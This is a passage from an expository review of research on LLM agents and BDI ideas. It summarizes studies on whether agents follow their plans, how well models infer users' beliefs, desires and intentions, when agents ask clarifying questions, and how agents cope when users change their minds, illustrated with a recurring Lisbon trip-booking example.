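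The models followed the plan to very different degrees. Devstral-small usually went through all four phases in order, but added steps of its own. When the plan put patching before reproduction, it often reproduced the bug first. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproduction on easy bugs, which may have been sensible. DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least of the four, yet its success rate fell sharply when Liu and colleagues removed the plan, so a written plan can help an agent even if the agent doesn't follow it closely.

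Repeating the plan every five steps improved success for all four models. This fits the explanation that a plan loses influence as the context fills with other material. The content of the plan mattered too, since leaving out one of the phases was worse overall than giving no plan. Some of that harm occurred because DeepSeek-R1 often produced tool calls in the wrong format when the plan lacked the reproduction phase.

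The agents in that study received their plan from the developers. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested plans that the models made themselves. Each model chose one of four methods: following a fixed plan, revising the plan after each step, dividing the task into subgoals for separate workers, or trying several plans and keeping the best result. In one condition, the model got its plan back as text and chose its actions one at a time. In another, the harness ran the chosen method.

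With the plan as text, the agents carried out all the checkable steps in order in 12% to 45% of runs on three of the four benchmarks, depending on the model and the benchmark. On the fourth, a web-browsing test, they did so in 42% to 68% of runs. They followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, the agents kept to 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven.

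Some decline is expected because a longer plan has more steps that can go wrong. If an agent kept to each step 85% of the time, it would complete 44% of five-step plans and 32% of seven-step plans, but the actual decline was steeper. The measured percentages are rough, because two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed only modestly better than chance about which had kept to the plan. The automatic checker agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

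Oota and colleagues also measured how many tasks the agents completed. The results for ALFWorld show why enforcing a plan is only part of the answer:

| How the agent worked | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stated plan | 44.0% | 53.5% | 11.2% |
| Plan given back as text | 48.0% | 54.0% | 15.3% |
| Harness ran the method the model chose | 72.1% | 66.7% | 56.0% |
| Harness always ran a fixed plan, without revising it | 55.6% | 55.0% | 51.5% |
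| Harness always tried several plans and kept the best result | 91.8% | 79.6% | 49.5% |

Stating a plan made little difference by itself. All three models did better when the harness ran the method they had chosen. But when the harness simply held them to a fixed plan, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 did only slightly better than with the plan as text. Much of their larger gain from the chosen method therefore seems to come from revising plans, dividing up the work or trying again. The method that tries several plans also allows more attempts at the task. DeepSeek-V4 did not gain on the web-browsing test, where it completed 46.0% of tasks when the harness ran its chosen method and 47.2% with the plan as text.

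None of the seven models in these two studies is among the strongest available now, and stronger ones may keep to their plans more often. A designer still can't assume that an agent will carry out an intention just because it has written one down.

### Making a stored intention count

The harness can give a stored intention the role it has in a classical BDI program. For instance, once the Lisbon agent has committed to the €420 ticket, the harness could block payment for any other fare until the agent has formally reconsidered. It could use the conditions in Fan and Lan's proposed record to determine when to reopen the choice. Repeating the plan in the context is easier and may be enough for steps the agent can undo, such as comparing hotels, but the model could still pay for the wrong ticket.

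None of this requires the model to have real intentions. The stored intention does have to be right, because a harness that enforces a record also enforces its mistakes, such as leaving out the user's wish for a refund. Agents can make mistakes even when they have the right requirements.

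## How well do language models infer a user's beliefs, desires and intentions?

People leave many of their wishes and most of their beliefs unsaid, so an agent has to infer them before its harness can store them. Eva inferred them with handwritten rules. Researchers now train or prompt language models to do it and check the results against conversations labelled with what the speaker believes, wants and intends.

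### Labelling a conversation turn by turn

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive World Model for Progressive BDI/E Trajectory Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, built CogWM, a language model that simulates a user. They wanted to follow how a chatbot affects its users during a conversation, and not only how the conversation ends. At each turn CogWM predicts the user's next remark and the state of mind behind it. The scheme adds emotion to the three BDI categories:

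| Label | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Belief | What the user believes, assumes or interprets, whether it is right, wrong or impossible to check |
| Desire | What the user wants, needs, prefers or avoids |
| Intention | What the user plans, decides, accepts, rejects or commits to doing |
| Emotion | The user's current feeling, from a list of twelve, and how strong it is |

Each belief, desire and intention also gets a score for how well it suits the purpose of the conversation. When a chatbot asks for a charity donation, for example, the intention score measures how committed the user is to donating. The scores measure progress toward the goal set for the chatbot, which may differ from the user's own goal.

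In one of their examples, a student worries about roommates who ignore the covid rules. The assistant suggests taking time off. The student refuses, because of an application to law school and because staying home would be bad for their mental health. The assistant then mentions that vaccination has begun in the UK. These are the labels for the student's next turn, with two models' predictions:

| | Label | CogWM | GPT-5.5 |
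|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Anxiety | Anxiety, frustration | Curiosity |
| Belief | Time off would harm the application and the student's mental health | The same | The vaccines are a good sign, and careless people have made the pandemic harder |
| Desire | To complete next semester's classes | The same | To hear that things may improve |
| Intention | To stay in school and take the classes | The same | To ask how the assistant has found the pandemic |

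The student actually replied that they were jealous and that things were much better outside the USA. The belief about vaccines that GPT-5.5 inferred fits this reply at least as well as the label does, but the two don't match. The label describes a lasting concern from earlier in the conversation, while GPT-5.5 described a reaction to the latest news. GPT-5.5 also could not have gotten the emotion right, because curiosity isn't one of the twelve emotions.

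A language model labelled each conversation in two steps. It first listed the user's beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions from the whole conversation, then assigned them to particular turns. This keeps the labels consistent from one turn to the next, but it also means they can draw on later turns, which an agent in the middle of the conversation wouldn't have.

The conversations came from four public collections, covering everyday chat, emotional support, recommendations and appeals for donations. They contained 150,454 user turns, and Ma and colleagues used 135,274 of these to train the open model Qwen3-14B with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. For each turn, the model received the conversation so far, the user's previous state, a task description and a user profile, and learned to produce the next state and remark.

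The profile makes the task easier because it can already contain the answer. In one example, the user's labelled desire is for marinated fish, which the profile lists as a preference. When Ma and colleagues removed the profile and the task description, CogWM's score for desires fell from 0.705 to 0.591. A booking agent would have no such profile for a new user.

### Which state is hardest to infer?

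CogWM named the right emotion in 77.6% of the scored turns, compared with 36.4% for GPT-5.5. Only emotion has a score of this right-or-wrong kind. For the other three labels, Ma and colleagues turned the prediction and the label into embeddings and measured how similar they were, with 1 meaning practically the same:

| Model | Belief | Desire | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 0.384 | 0.358 | 0.416 |
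| GPT-5.5 | 0.474 | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| CogWM | 0.773 | 0.705 | 0.458 |

A similarity of 0.773 doesn't mean that 77% of the beliefs were right, because sentences about the same subject tend to have similar embeddings. For example, "will buy the refundable ticket" may score well against "won't buy the refundable ticket".

Training roughly doubled the scores for beliefs and desires but hardly changed the score for intentions, probably because there were few examples of intentions to learn from. People often say what they think or want without committing to anything, and 91.4% of the intention labels were empty. When the models also received the user's actual remark, GPT-5.5, which had no special training, scored slightly higher on intentions (0.471) than CogWM did (0.452). GPT-5.5 scored about the same on all three labels.

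Even CogWM's low score for intentions is uncertain. Another table in the same paper gives 0.554 for what appears to be the same model and test. A language model that graded the predictions from 1 to 5 gave CogWM's intentions 4.75, the highest mark of any label. The grader may also have given credit for correct predictions that there was no intention, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

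Because most intention labels are empty, a model that always answered "no intention" would be right more than nine times out of ten. Ma and colleagues therefore scored only turns where the user had some state to find. This is reasonable, but the score doesn't measure how often a model finds an intention in a turn that has none. For a booking agent, that mistake is more expensive than missing an intention, because a user who asks what the €420 ticket costs with a seat reservation may not have decided to buy it.

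Many of the same researchers obtained a different order in an earlier study of persuasion, *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026). They reasoned backward from a remark to the intention behind it, then to the desire behind the intention and the belief behind the desire. This resembles plan recognition, with a language model in place of the logical rules.

In practice, the researchers skipped the first step, inferring intentions, because language models did it poorly and a mistake would carry over into the later steps. They used a short summary of the dialogue instead and did not score it. They reduced desire to the user's attitude toward the persuader's proposal, which could be unwilling, hesitant or willing. Beliefs were short statements for or against the proposal. GPT-5 got 71.6% of the attitudes right but scored 21.8% on beliefs.

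The two figures aren't comparable, because a model can get about a third of the attitudes right by picking one of three at random, whereas a belief can be worded in any way. GPT-5 graded the predicted beliefs, giving full marks for matching the label's direction and reason, and half marks for matching only the direction. A model that always got the direction right but never the reason would score 50%. GPT-5 is unlikely to have predicted the users' attitudes so well and still missed the direction of their beliefs most of the time, so some of the gap probably comes from how the labels were worded.

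The results for the small model Qwen3-8B suggest the same thing. It scored 38.6% on beliefs without help, well above GPT-5, and 54.6% after Ma and colleagues added similar labelled dialogues to its prompt. Those examples may have taught it something about people, but they also showed it how the annotators phrase a belief.

So there is no general answer to which state is hardest to infer. Intentions are the rarest in these conversations and gained least from training. Beliefs had the lowest score in the persuasion study, but that study didn't test intentions.

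### Who decides what the user meant?

None of these labels came from the users. For CogWM, six people checked the language model's labels in 300 of the 23,872 conversations. They judged that it had found 79% of the beliefs, desires and intentions present, and that 77% of those it listed were correct. Any model that reproduced the labels perfectly would therefore also reproduce their mistakes. Each person checked a different set of 50 conversations, so nobody knows how often two of them would have agreed.

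In the persuasion study, a language model drafted the labels and people corrected them. To become annotators, candidates had to agree with a set of reference answers more than 90% of the time, and 8 of 23 failed. The researchers discarded passages on which annotators couldn't agree. This makes the labels more consistent, but it also removes cases in which a user's state is unclear, which an agent still has to handle.

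A sensible reading can also be wrong under the annotation rules. In one dialogue, Mary advises John to study online privacy before a job interview. John thanks her but says he isn't sure how relevant it is and that he is mostly focused on digital infrastructure. GPT-5 classed him as hesitant. The correct label was "unwilling", because under the rules "I am not sure" counts as a negative statement and nothing John said counts as positive. An agent that followed this rule with the Lisbon user would treat "I'm not sure about the second night" as a refusal.

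High scores on annotators' labels therefore show that a model interprets people as the annotators do. This can be useful because people often understand each other, but it doesn't show that the user would agree with the interpretation. Ma and colleagues say that CogWM's states still need checking against people's own experience.

### Does inferring the states improve what an agent does?

According to *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), a good reason to store beliefs and desires as separate variables is that a model can then answer questions about what someone would do if one of them changed. If the Lisbon user sets a limit of €600 because they believe refundable tickets are cheap, telling them the price may change the limit, but it won't if they simply don't want to spend more. An agent that has only learned that this user tends to choose cheap trips can't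 tell which is the case.

Learning to label the user's state made CogWM much better at predicting those labels, but the experiments don't show clearly whether it also helped CogWM predict what users say next. For comparison, Ma and colleagues trained a second copy of Qwen3-14B to predict only the user's next remark, without any labels for the state behind it. Its predictions shared slightly more wording with the real remarks than CogWM's did (0.427 against 0.417). But a language model that graded how well the predictions matched the real remarks, on a scale from 1 to 5, gave CogWM 3.32 and the second copy only 1.13. That grade is hard to interpret, because the untrained Qwen3-14B got 2.41 even though its predictions shared far less wording with the real remarks.

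In *Mental World Modeling*, Fei and Zhao (2026) found a benefit for predicting actions. They created 448 fictional scenes as text, pictures or video, each with six possible next actions for one character, and tested eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The scores below are averages over the models and close to the percentage of right answers.

| What the model did before it answered | Score |
|---|---|
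| Nothing | 63.3 |
| Reasoned step by step | 74.6 |
| Reasoned six times and took a majority vote | 77.9 |
| Wrote free-form notes on the situation | 80.3 |
| Filled in separate fields for the physical scene and the characters' minds | 82.6 |
| Also worked out what the character could know and what each action would lead to | 87.9 |
| The same, without the fields for minds | 75.8 |
| People | 98.5 |

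Leaving out the characters' mental states lowered the score by 12.1 points. This version also did worse than a plain majority vote, in which the models could consider what the characters wanted, so some of the loss comes from making a model ignore something it would normally consider. Replacing free-form notes with separate fields raised the score by 2.3 points, which is a fairer measure of what the structure adds.

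Besides beliefs, desires and intentions, the fields include emotions, personality, relationships and social rules, and Fei and Zhao didn't remove these fields one at a time. In one scene, Amy wants to finish a painting, but her roommate Lisa, who wrongly believes that Amy has finished for the day, has left a sports bag in front of the desk. Amy could move the bag or ask Lisa to move it. Either would get her back to the painting, so a record of her desire alone wouldn't settle the choice. The right answer is to ask, because Lisa said earlier that she didn't want anyone to move her things without permission.

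Fei and Zhao also gave the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the correct description of each scene in place of its own, which raised its score from 90.7 to 93.5. Giving it the correct consequences of each action raised the score slightly more, to 94.2. An agent can understand its user and still misjudge how the user will react to its actions.

Fei and Zhao's models only had to choose from a list, but the persuasion study included a live test. Six volunteers talked with Qwen3-8B, which used the step-by-step method, and with GPT-5. Five graduate students then compared the replies. They found Qwen3-8B more persuasive in 43% of comparisons and GPT-5 in 26%, and called the rest ties. This is some evidence that the method improves what an agent does, at least from the persuader's point of view. But the method also supplied examples from other persuasion dialogues, and Ma and colleagues didn't test a version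 without the desire and belief steps, so the examples alone might explain the result.

Iida and Osawa (2026) better isolate the effect of separate steps in a small Japanese experiment, *Intention inference that does not improve with language model performance improves when combined with a cognitive model* (title roughly translated). Their scene depends on Kyoto manners. A guest has stayed for two hours, and the host, who wants the guest to leave, says "What a nice watch you're wearing." The model had to reply as the guest. It always received both people's beliefs and desires, so it had to infer only the host's intention.

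In one version, the model received this information in a single prompt and answered directly. In another, a program called the model three times to infer the host's intention, form the guest's own intention, and write the reply. A third version put all three steps in one prompt. Over 900 runs, the separate calls led to more replies that took the hint. With the direct prompt, GPT-3.5 and the much newer GPT-5.2 each succeeded at most 60% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did worse than GPT-3.5. The steps clearly helped here, but the test used only one scene, one of the researchers judged most of the replies, and the model didn't have to infer the beliefs and desires.

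None of these experiments tests whether an agent serves a user better with separate records of the user's beliefs, desires and intentions than with the same information in ordinary notes. So far, the case for having an agent consider the user's state is much stronger than the case for dividing that state into these three parts.

### Asking about what is missing

An agent can also ask users what they want. *Tell Me More!* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early test of this, Intention-in-Interaction (IN3). It gave agents vague tasks and tested whether they noticed the vagueness and asked about the missing details, each labelled by importance. Qian and colleagues also trained a model, Mistral-Interact, to ask such questions and turn the answers into a clear goal before another agent started work. In IN3, "intention" means whatever the request left out, so a missing preference and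 a missing decision count as the same thing.

Researchers still use IN3, but scores are now fairly high. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question on 85.6% of the vague instructions and decided correctly whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions, vague and clear, so it must have asked needlessly on more than 16% of the clear ones.

An agent can ask many questions without asking useful ones. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which scores how well assistants support their users' control, deducts four points out of ten if the questions miss the most important unknown. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), each task has a list of missing details, so a grader can check whether the agent covered them. Huang and colleagues count only questions that an agent puts to the user, so an agent that notes its doubts privately and carries on gets no credit.

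Newer tests also check whether asking the user questions helps the agent finish the task. *AmbiBench* (2026) gives phone-operating agents instructions at four levels of clarity. AutoGLM completed 65.2% of tasks with detailed instructions, but every agent that couldn't ask questions did much worse when the instructions were incomplete or ambiguous. Fairy, which could ask questions, was weaker on clear tasks but outperformed stronger agents on ambiguous ones.

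*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) removed details from shopping and household tasks, leaving goals such as "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked for clarification, it received the full original goal and continued. This links asking to success, but a poor question gets the same answer as a good one, so the test measures only whether the agent asks when it needs to.

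*Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) sets a harder task. The simulated user has limited patience and a hidden set of requirements, which may change. Every question and every proposed result uses up some of that patience, so agents have to choose their questions. A program checks whether each result meets the requirements. The methods compared include ProductAgent, which asks about a feature when the answer would distinguish between the options that are still plausible, and SAGE, which asks only if the answer would be useful enough to justify interrupting the user.

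Under ProductAgent's rule, the agent planning the Lisbon trip would favour asking whether a refundable ticket matters more than the second night or the €600 limit, because the answer determines which of the three possible trips to choose. It could ask this without first deciding whether the refundable ticket is a desire or an intention.

Tests that remove details from a complete request have another advantage over labelled conversations, because their designers know what is missing and nobody has to guess what a user was thinking. But the simulated user in these tests always has an answer ready, whereas the travellers Sun and colleagues interviewed often worked out their preferences as they planned.

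## Can agents keep up when users change their minds?

Even when an agent has understood its user correctly, its plan can become outdated. Suppose the Lisbon agent has settled on the €420 non-refundable ticket but hasn't paid yet, and the user writes, "I'll be staying with a friend, so I don't need the hotel." The agent should drop the hotel, but it should also reconsider the tickets. It rejected the €510 refundable ticket because adding the €160 hotel would have exceeded the €600 budget, but without the hotel that ticket fits.

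Intent drift occurs when requirements the user has replaced or withdrawn still affect what the agent does. Booking the hotel anyway would be an obvious example. Dropping the hotel but still buying the €420 ticket would be harder to notice, because the final plan no longer includes a hotel.

### Measuring intent drift

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, built a benchmark called IntentFlux to measure this failure. They treat what the user wants as a set of separate goals, G, which the user can change in three ways:

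```
add       "a window seat"             G ∪ {g}
delete    "a hotel for two nights"    G \ {g}
replace   "at most €600" by "€700"    (G \ {g}) ∪ {g'}
```

Zhang and colleagues started with existing tasks that come with a grader, such as writing code, solving maths problems, querying databases and calling tools. They split each task into goals and planned a dialogue that ends with exactly those goals in force, so the original grader can still score the answer. During the dialogue, the simulated user mentions values and later replaces them. It also makes requests, called decoys, that it later withdraws. The researchers kept a decoy only if following it would change the grader's result. At the end, the user asks for the answer without repeating what it wants.

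Eight models each worked on 125 tasks. The table gives the share of tasks on which each of five models earned full marks. The hard dialogues contain more replaced and withdrawn requests than the easy ones.

| Model | Final task in one message | Easy dialogue | Hard dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | 34.4% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.4% | 36.8% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.2% | 38.4% | 26.4% |
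| GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 37.6% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0% | 44.8% | 19.2% |

The first column makes the models look weaker than they were, because full marks are almost impossible to get on 42 of the tasks, which involve describing tables or summarising documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash got full marks on none of these. It solved 79 of the other 83 tasks when it received the final version directly, but only 33 after a hard dialogue.

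Hard dialogues are also longer, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether length alone could explain the loss. They gave Qwen3.5-122B all the final requirements in the first message, followed by messages confirming that nothing had changed. Its average score, with partial credit, was 0.734, compared with 0.778 when it received the task in a single message and 0.469 in dialogues with the same number of turns that contained revisions. Length therefore explains little of the overall loss. In maths, however, the model scored 0.952 with a single message and 0.667 in both kinds of long dialogue, apparently because it committed to an answer too early.

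The long dialogue without revisions also gave all the requirements at once, while the one with revisions spread them over many messages. The gap of 0.265 therefore includes the difficulty of combining scattered requirements, as well as any influence from outdated ones.

### Scattered requirements or changed ones?

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, separated these two effects. In one of their 414 tasks, a chef buys four bags of onions and the model has to work out the cost. The simulated user gives the details one at a time. In some versions, the user also proposes changing four bags to two, and then accepts or rejects the change. These are the average results for eight models:

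| How the user gives the task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 91.7% |
| Details spread over several messages | 55.4% |
| The same, plus two questions that change nothing | 51.0% |
| The same, plus a change that the user accepts | 49.9% |
| The same, plus a change that the user rejects | 47.4% |

Spreading out the task lowered scores by 36 points before the user changed anything. A rejected change lowered them by another 8 points, but two harmless questions alone lowered them by more than 4, so the rejection accounts for less than half of the 8-point drop.

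The test itself may account for part of the 36 points. On database tasks with scattered details, five models ranging from the small Qwen3.6-27B to Claude Sonnet 5 all scored 42% or 43%. Models of such different strength would be unlikely to get such similar scores unless something in the set-up was limiting them.

The finding about rejected changes is less open to this objection, since it compares dialogues with the same set-up. It is also odd, because a user who rejects a proposal still wants what they wanted before. In one example, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny earns $0.50, and the model has to say how much more Jairus earns for 20 tasks. The user suggests $0.90 for Jairus, then decides against it. GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway and answered $8 instead of $6. When models solved a task without a proposal but failed it after a rejected one, about 60% of their wrong answers contained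 the rejected content. Chen and colleagues suggest that models treat whatever the user has mentioned as if it were in effect.

A user who asks the Lisbon agent "What if I stayed only one night?" and then says "No, keep it at two" might therefore still get one night. The risk grows if the user keeps wavering. In tests of four models, four rejected proposals in a row lowered accuracy by 20.8 points, compared with 8.1 points for the same number of neutral exchanges.

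Averaged over the four types of task, the small Qwen3-8B lost about 19 points when the user rejected a change, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 3. Claude Sonnet 5 lost nothing when the user accepted a change.

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, also found that strong models cope well with simple changes. They worked backward from existing tasks, so that a user who finally wants a restaurant in Brooklyn might first ask for one in New York. Besides revealing details and revising them, their simulated users switch tasks, for example from finding a restaurant to booking a table there. These are GPT-5.5's results when each kind of change happened twice:

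| Kind of change | Maths | Database queries | Web research | Software bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, whole task in one message | 99.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 86.0% |
| New details | 96.0% | 76.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| Revised details | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| Switched task | 87.5% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| All three kinds | 80.5% | 71.0% | 57.0% | 80.0% |

Revisions lowered GPT-5.5's score by at most four points. In maths and database work, switching tasks was harder than revising them, since the model has to discard most of the earlier task but keep the details that are still relevant. Tack and colleagues also had an older model, GPT-5.1, describe what the user currently wanted after each turn. It was right 96% of the time after two revisions and 82% after two switches.

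Replacing one value is therefore a fairly small problem for a strong model. The much larger losses in IntentFlux probably come from combining many scattered goals with many outdated ones. The Lisbon user's message is short and clear, but besides replacing a value, it removes the reason for an earlier decision.

### Changes in the middle of a task

In most of these tests, the model only has to give the right answer at the end. An agent that works on a website also changes the site along the way, and those changes remain when the user changes their mind.

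In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied this with InterruptBench, a set of 165 tasks on copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. In one task, the user wants to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University. After the agent has entered a starting point and requested directions, the user says the trip starts from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. In one run, the agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the form, so it reported times for the wrong route. In a successful run, it changed the form, recalculated the route and answered. Similarly, the Lisbon agent could record that the user no longer wants a hotel but leave the room in the booking site's shopping basket.

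In InterruptBench, the user interrupts about 60% of the way through the task to add, correct or withdraw a requirement. The strongest of the six models, Claude Opus 4.5, completed just over half of the tasks that involved a correction. Most successful runs recovered within about ten actions. Agents that never received the correction almost always failed. They did noticeably better when they were not told of a withdrawal, presumably because following an unnecessary requirement often still leads to an acceptable result. IntentFlux excludes such cases by keeping only the decoys that affect the grade.

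In another of their experiments, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 5% with no interruptions to 42% with three. Each interruption supplied information that the task required, so the increase doesn't mean that interruption itself helps an agent.

*DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models. Its simulated user changes the requirements when the agent reaches a certain stage, such as seeing the first search results, so that fast and slow agents receive the change at a comparable point. Some changes depend on what the agent finds. For example, a user who has asked to avoid overnight flights adds, "If daytime flights cost more than $150 extra, overnight flights are acceptable." The agent has to compare prices to determine whether overnight flights are now allowed.

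The best agent, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, met every requirement in 43.1% of the 181 tasks, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash at 42.5%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 36.5% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 28.2%. An agent could respond sensibly to a change and still get the result wrong. In one run, one agent correctly worked out that a cheaper option had become acceptable, then chose a more expensive one.

However, the low success rates don't show that changes are the main problem, because long web tasks are hard in any case. In 30 tasks where the user only added requirements, DynaRev also ran the agents with all the requirements given at the start. Adding requirements along the way improved the score in 32% of the comparisons and lowered it in 28%. GPT-6.1 Sol did better when it received them gradually, while Claude Opus 5.5 did worse. Replacing requirements could be more harmful, but this comparison didn't include it.

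### Changes that the user doesn't announce

The Lisbon user tells the agent that the hotel is no longer needed, but users don't always say when they change their minds. *Beyond Oracle Communication* tests agents on such silent changes, using simulated users. An agent's own question can cause a change, as when a user who is asked "Would you like a refundable ticket?" starts to care about refunds. The agent then has to discover the change by asking more questions before the user runs out of patience.

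Asking the user helped, but how much depended on the task. In a simulated online shop, an agent that never asked succeeded in 45.9% of cases where the user's wishes had changed, compared with 53.3% for the best agent that asked. In a simulated customer-service test, where agents could change a shopper's orders, the figures were 33.3% and 61.9%.

The benchmark also measures how often an agent fails by doing what the user used to want. In the online shop, an agent called Belief Graph had the lowest score for this mistake, 4.4, compared with 9.7 for the agent that never asked. But Belief Graph also completed the fewest tasks, 45.6%, fewer even than the agent that never asked. An agent can therefore avoid acting on old wishes without finding out the current ones.

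Sometimes the user doesn't notice that a change matters. In *TurnFlow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in conversations with a simulated user. In the simplest category, the models had to keep track of explicit requirements as they changed, and each model passed between 87% and 96% of the tests. In the goal shift category, the user starts asking about practical details while a major decision is still open, even though something they have said casts doubt on the whole plan. The models passed only 25% of these tests on average, ranging from 11% for Qwen3.6-27B to 54% for Kimi K3.

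In a Lisbon version of such a test, a user who is undecided about attending in person might mention that the conference has moved online and then ask which seat to reserve. A model could retain all of this and still recommend a window seat. To pass, it would have to point out that the trip may no longer make sense.

A language model helped write the rules used to grade the answers. People who checked 100 of the scenarios found the rules valid in 89, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but invalid rules could hardly account for the difference between about 90% and 25%. The researchers also tried reminding the models to track the user's requirements and showing them summaries. Individual models gained up to 7.3%, but no method raised the overall pass rate by more than 0.6%. A summary that lists both the online conference and the seat request doesn't include an instruction to reconsider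 the decision.

### Keeping a record of what is still in force

When the difficulty is knowing which requirements apply, an agent can keep an active state, an explicit record of the user's current requirements. Zhang and colleagues built a harness called StateForge that does this. A language model called the tracker updates the record after each user message. The harness inserts the record just before the user's latest message, so the model doing the task receives the current requirements along with the earlier conversation. Another component tracks the required output format, and a final check can make the model try again if the answer is in the wrong format.

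The record distinguishes what the user said from what the agent concluded. When the user withdraws a goal, the tracker should also remove the conclusions that rested on it. The Lisbon agent's record might change like this:

```
before the message about the friend

  stated      reach Lisbon for the conference
              hotel for two nights
              at most €600 in total
              refundable ticket, if possible

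  concluded   the refundable ticket is too expensive
                  because of: the hotel, the €600 limit
              buy the €420 ticket
                  because of: the conclusion above

after the message

  stated      reach Lisbon for the conference
              at most €600 in total
              refundable ticket, if possible

  concluded   (nothing yet)
```

If the tracker removed only the line about the hotel, the agent would still believe that the refundable ticket was too expensive. A summary of the conversation could preserve the same mistake, because "we chose the €420 ticket to stay under €600" still sounds reasonable. Once the tracker removes both conclusions, the agent has to compare the fares again and finds that the €510 ticket meets every remaining requirement.

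The tracker also has to determine whether the €600 limit still applies. The user set it for a trip with a hotel, and might want to spend less on a trip without one. IntentFlux treats goals as separate items, so deleting one leaves the others unchanged. In an actual conversation, withdrawing one requirement can change what another means, and the agent may have to ask the user.

Zhang and colleagues tested StateForge with Qwen3.5-122B on medium-difficulty dialogues and compared it with two other harnesses that shorten the history:

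| What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| The dialogue alone | 0.367 |
| The dialogue, with Deep Agents' running summary | 0.354 |
| The dialogue, compressed by OpenHarness | 0.392 |
| The dialogue and StateForge's record | 0.467 |
| The dialogue and the correct final requirements | 0.549 |
| The final requirements in a single message, without the dialogue | 0.778 |

StateForge recovered about a quarter of the loss. Giving the model the correct requirements recovered more, so the tracker evidently makes mistakes. But even with the correct requirements, the model scored far lower than it did without the old dialogue, which suggests that stating the user's current requirements doesn't fully offset the effect of the earlier conversation.

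It isn't clear that the structure of the record matters. In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues compared StateForge with simple recaps that used the same number of model calls and the same amount of text. StateForge scored 0.428, one recap 0.441 and another 0.403. With 125 tasks, these differences could easily be due to chance, so the experiment did not show that the recaps were worse than StateForge. It also did not test a version of StateForge that lacked only the removal of outdated conclusions, the feature that would help most in the Lisbon case.

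Other experiments also support restating the current requirements, in whatever form. DynaRev tested several ways of handling a change with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Combining all the user's instructions into one up-to-date request and letting the agent continue from the page it was on raised its average score from 0.647 to 0.718 and reduced the number of steps it needed. Deleting the conversation history made almost no difference. Restarting the browser lowered the score to 0.586, because the agent had to repeat work that was still useful. For the Lisbon trip, the agent would keep the fares it has already found and reconsider only the choice between them.

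When Tack and colleagues restated the correct requirements to GPT-5.5 at every turn, its accuracy on database queries after users switched tasks rose from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached with a single message. In simulated deliveries and travel bookings, Zhang and colleagues found that revisions lowered the average score from 0.697 to 0.594, and that the loss disappeared when the user repeated their final wishes at the end. However, the share of fully completed tasks was 19% in all three conditions.

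A record can also lose information, especially if it is short. In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) had models read conversations in which a fact changes, such as where someone lives. GPT-5.4 answered 92% of questions about the current fact correctly when it could see the full conversation, but 77% when it had to rely on its own notes, which were limited to 300 characters and rewritten after each session. In Patel's examples, the notes contain neither the old fact nor the new one. When asked where Rachel had moved, the model said it had no information about Rachel. So some of the errors seem to come from lost information rather than intent drift.

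Giving the model more space for notes may not solve this. When Patel made the conversations 24 times longer, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 68% to 28%. It stayed at 28% when the notes were also allowed to be 24 times longer, although this test had only 25 questions.

Training is another option. In the study of rejected changes, researchers trained four small and medium-sized models to answer a task spread over several messages and revised along the way as they would if the final version came in a single message. Accuracy rose by 10.8 points on average, but Qwen3-8B's accuracy on maths problems with a rejected change fell from 38% to 23%. Zhang and colleagues found that a tracker with 9 billion parameters did about as well as one with 122 billion, so keeping the record may not require a large model. Neither group tried its approach with the strongest current models, so it isn't clear how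 much those models would gain.

### What these systems share with BDI agents

StateForge uses several ideas from BDI, though none of these systems is a BDI agent. It stores goals explicitly instead of leaving the model to find them in the conversation, and it revises them when something changes. It also records what each conclusion depends on, much as Eva recorded the user's goal as the reason for its own goal.

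IntentFlux, however, doesn't distinguish between kinds of goals. The €600 limit and the wish for a refundable ticket are both members of the set G, and nothing marks one as a decision and the other as a preference. While the user is staying with the friend, the €510 ticket satisfies both. If the friend cancels and the user needs the hotel again, the two goals conflict, and G doesn't show which should take priority.

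StateForge also has no step at which the agent decides whether to take on a goal. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), which looks for goals inside language models, lists such deliberate adoption among the attributes philosophers, including Bratman, have given to goals. StateForge records whatever its tracker infers the user wants. Eva at least checked first that the user's goal didn't conflict with one of its own.

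The record also contains no intentions of the agent's own. "Buy the €420 ticket" is a conclusion that the tracker can remove at any time, without any commitment strategy. That does no harm before the agent has paid, when comparing tickets again takes little work. On longer tasks, an agent that reconsidered its plans after every message could waste a lot of work, as happened when the DynaRev researchers restarted the agents' browsers.

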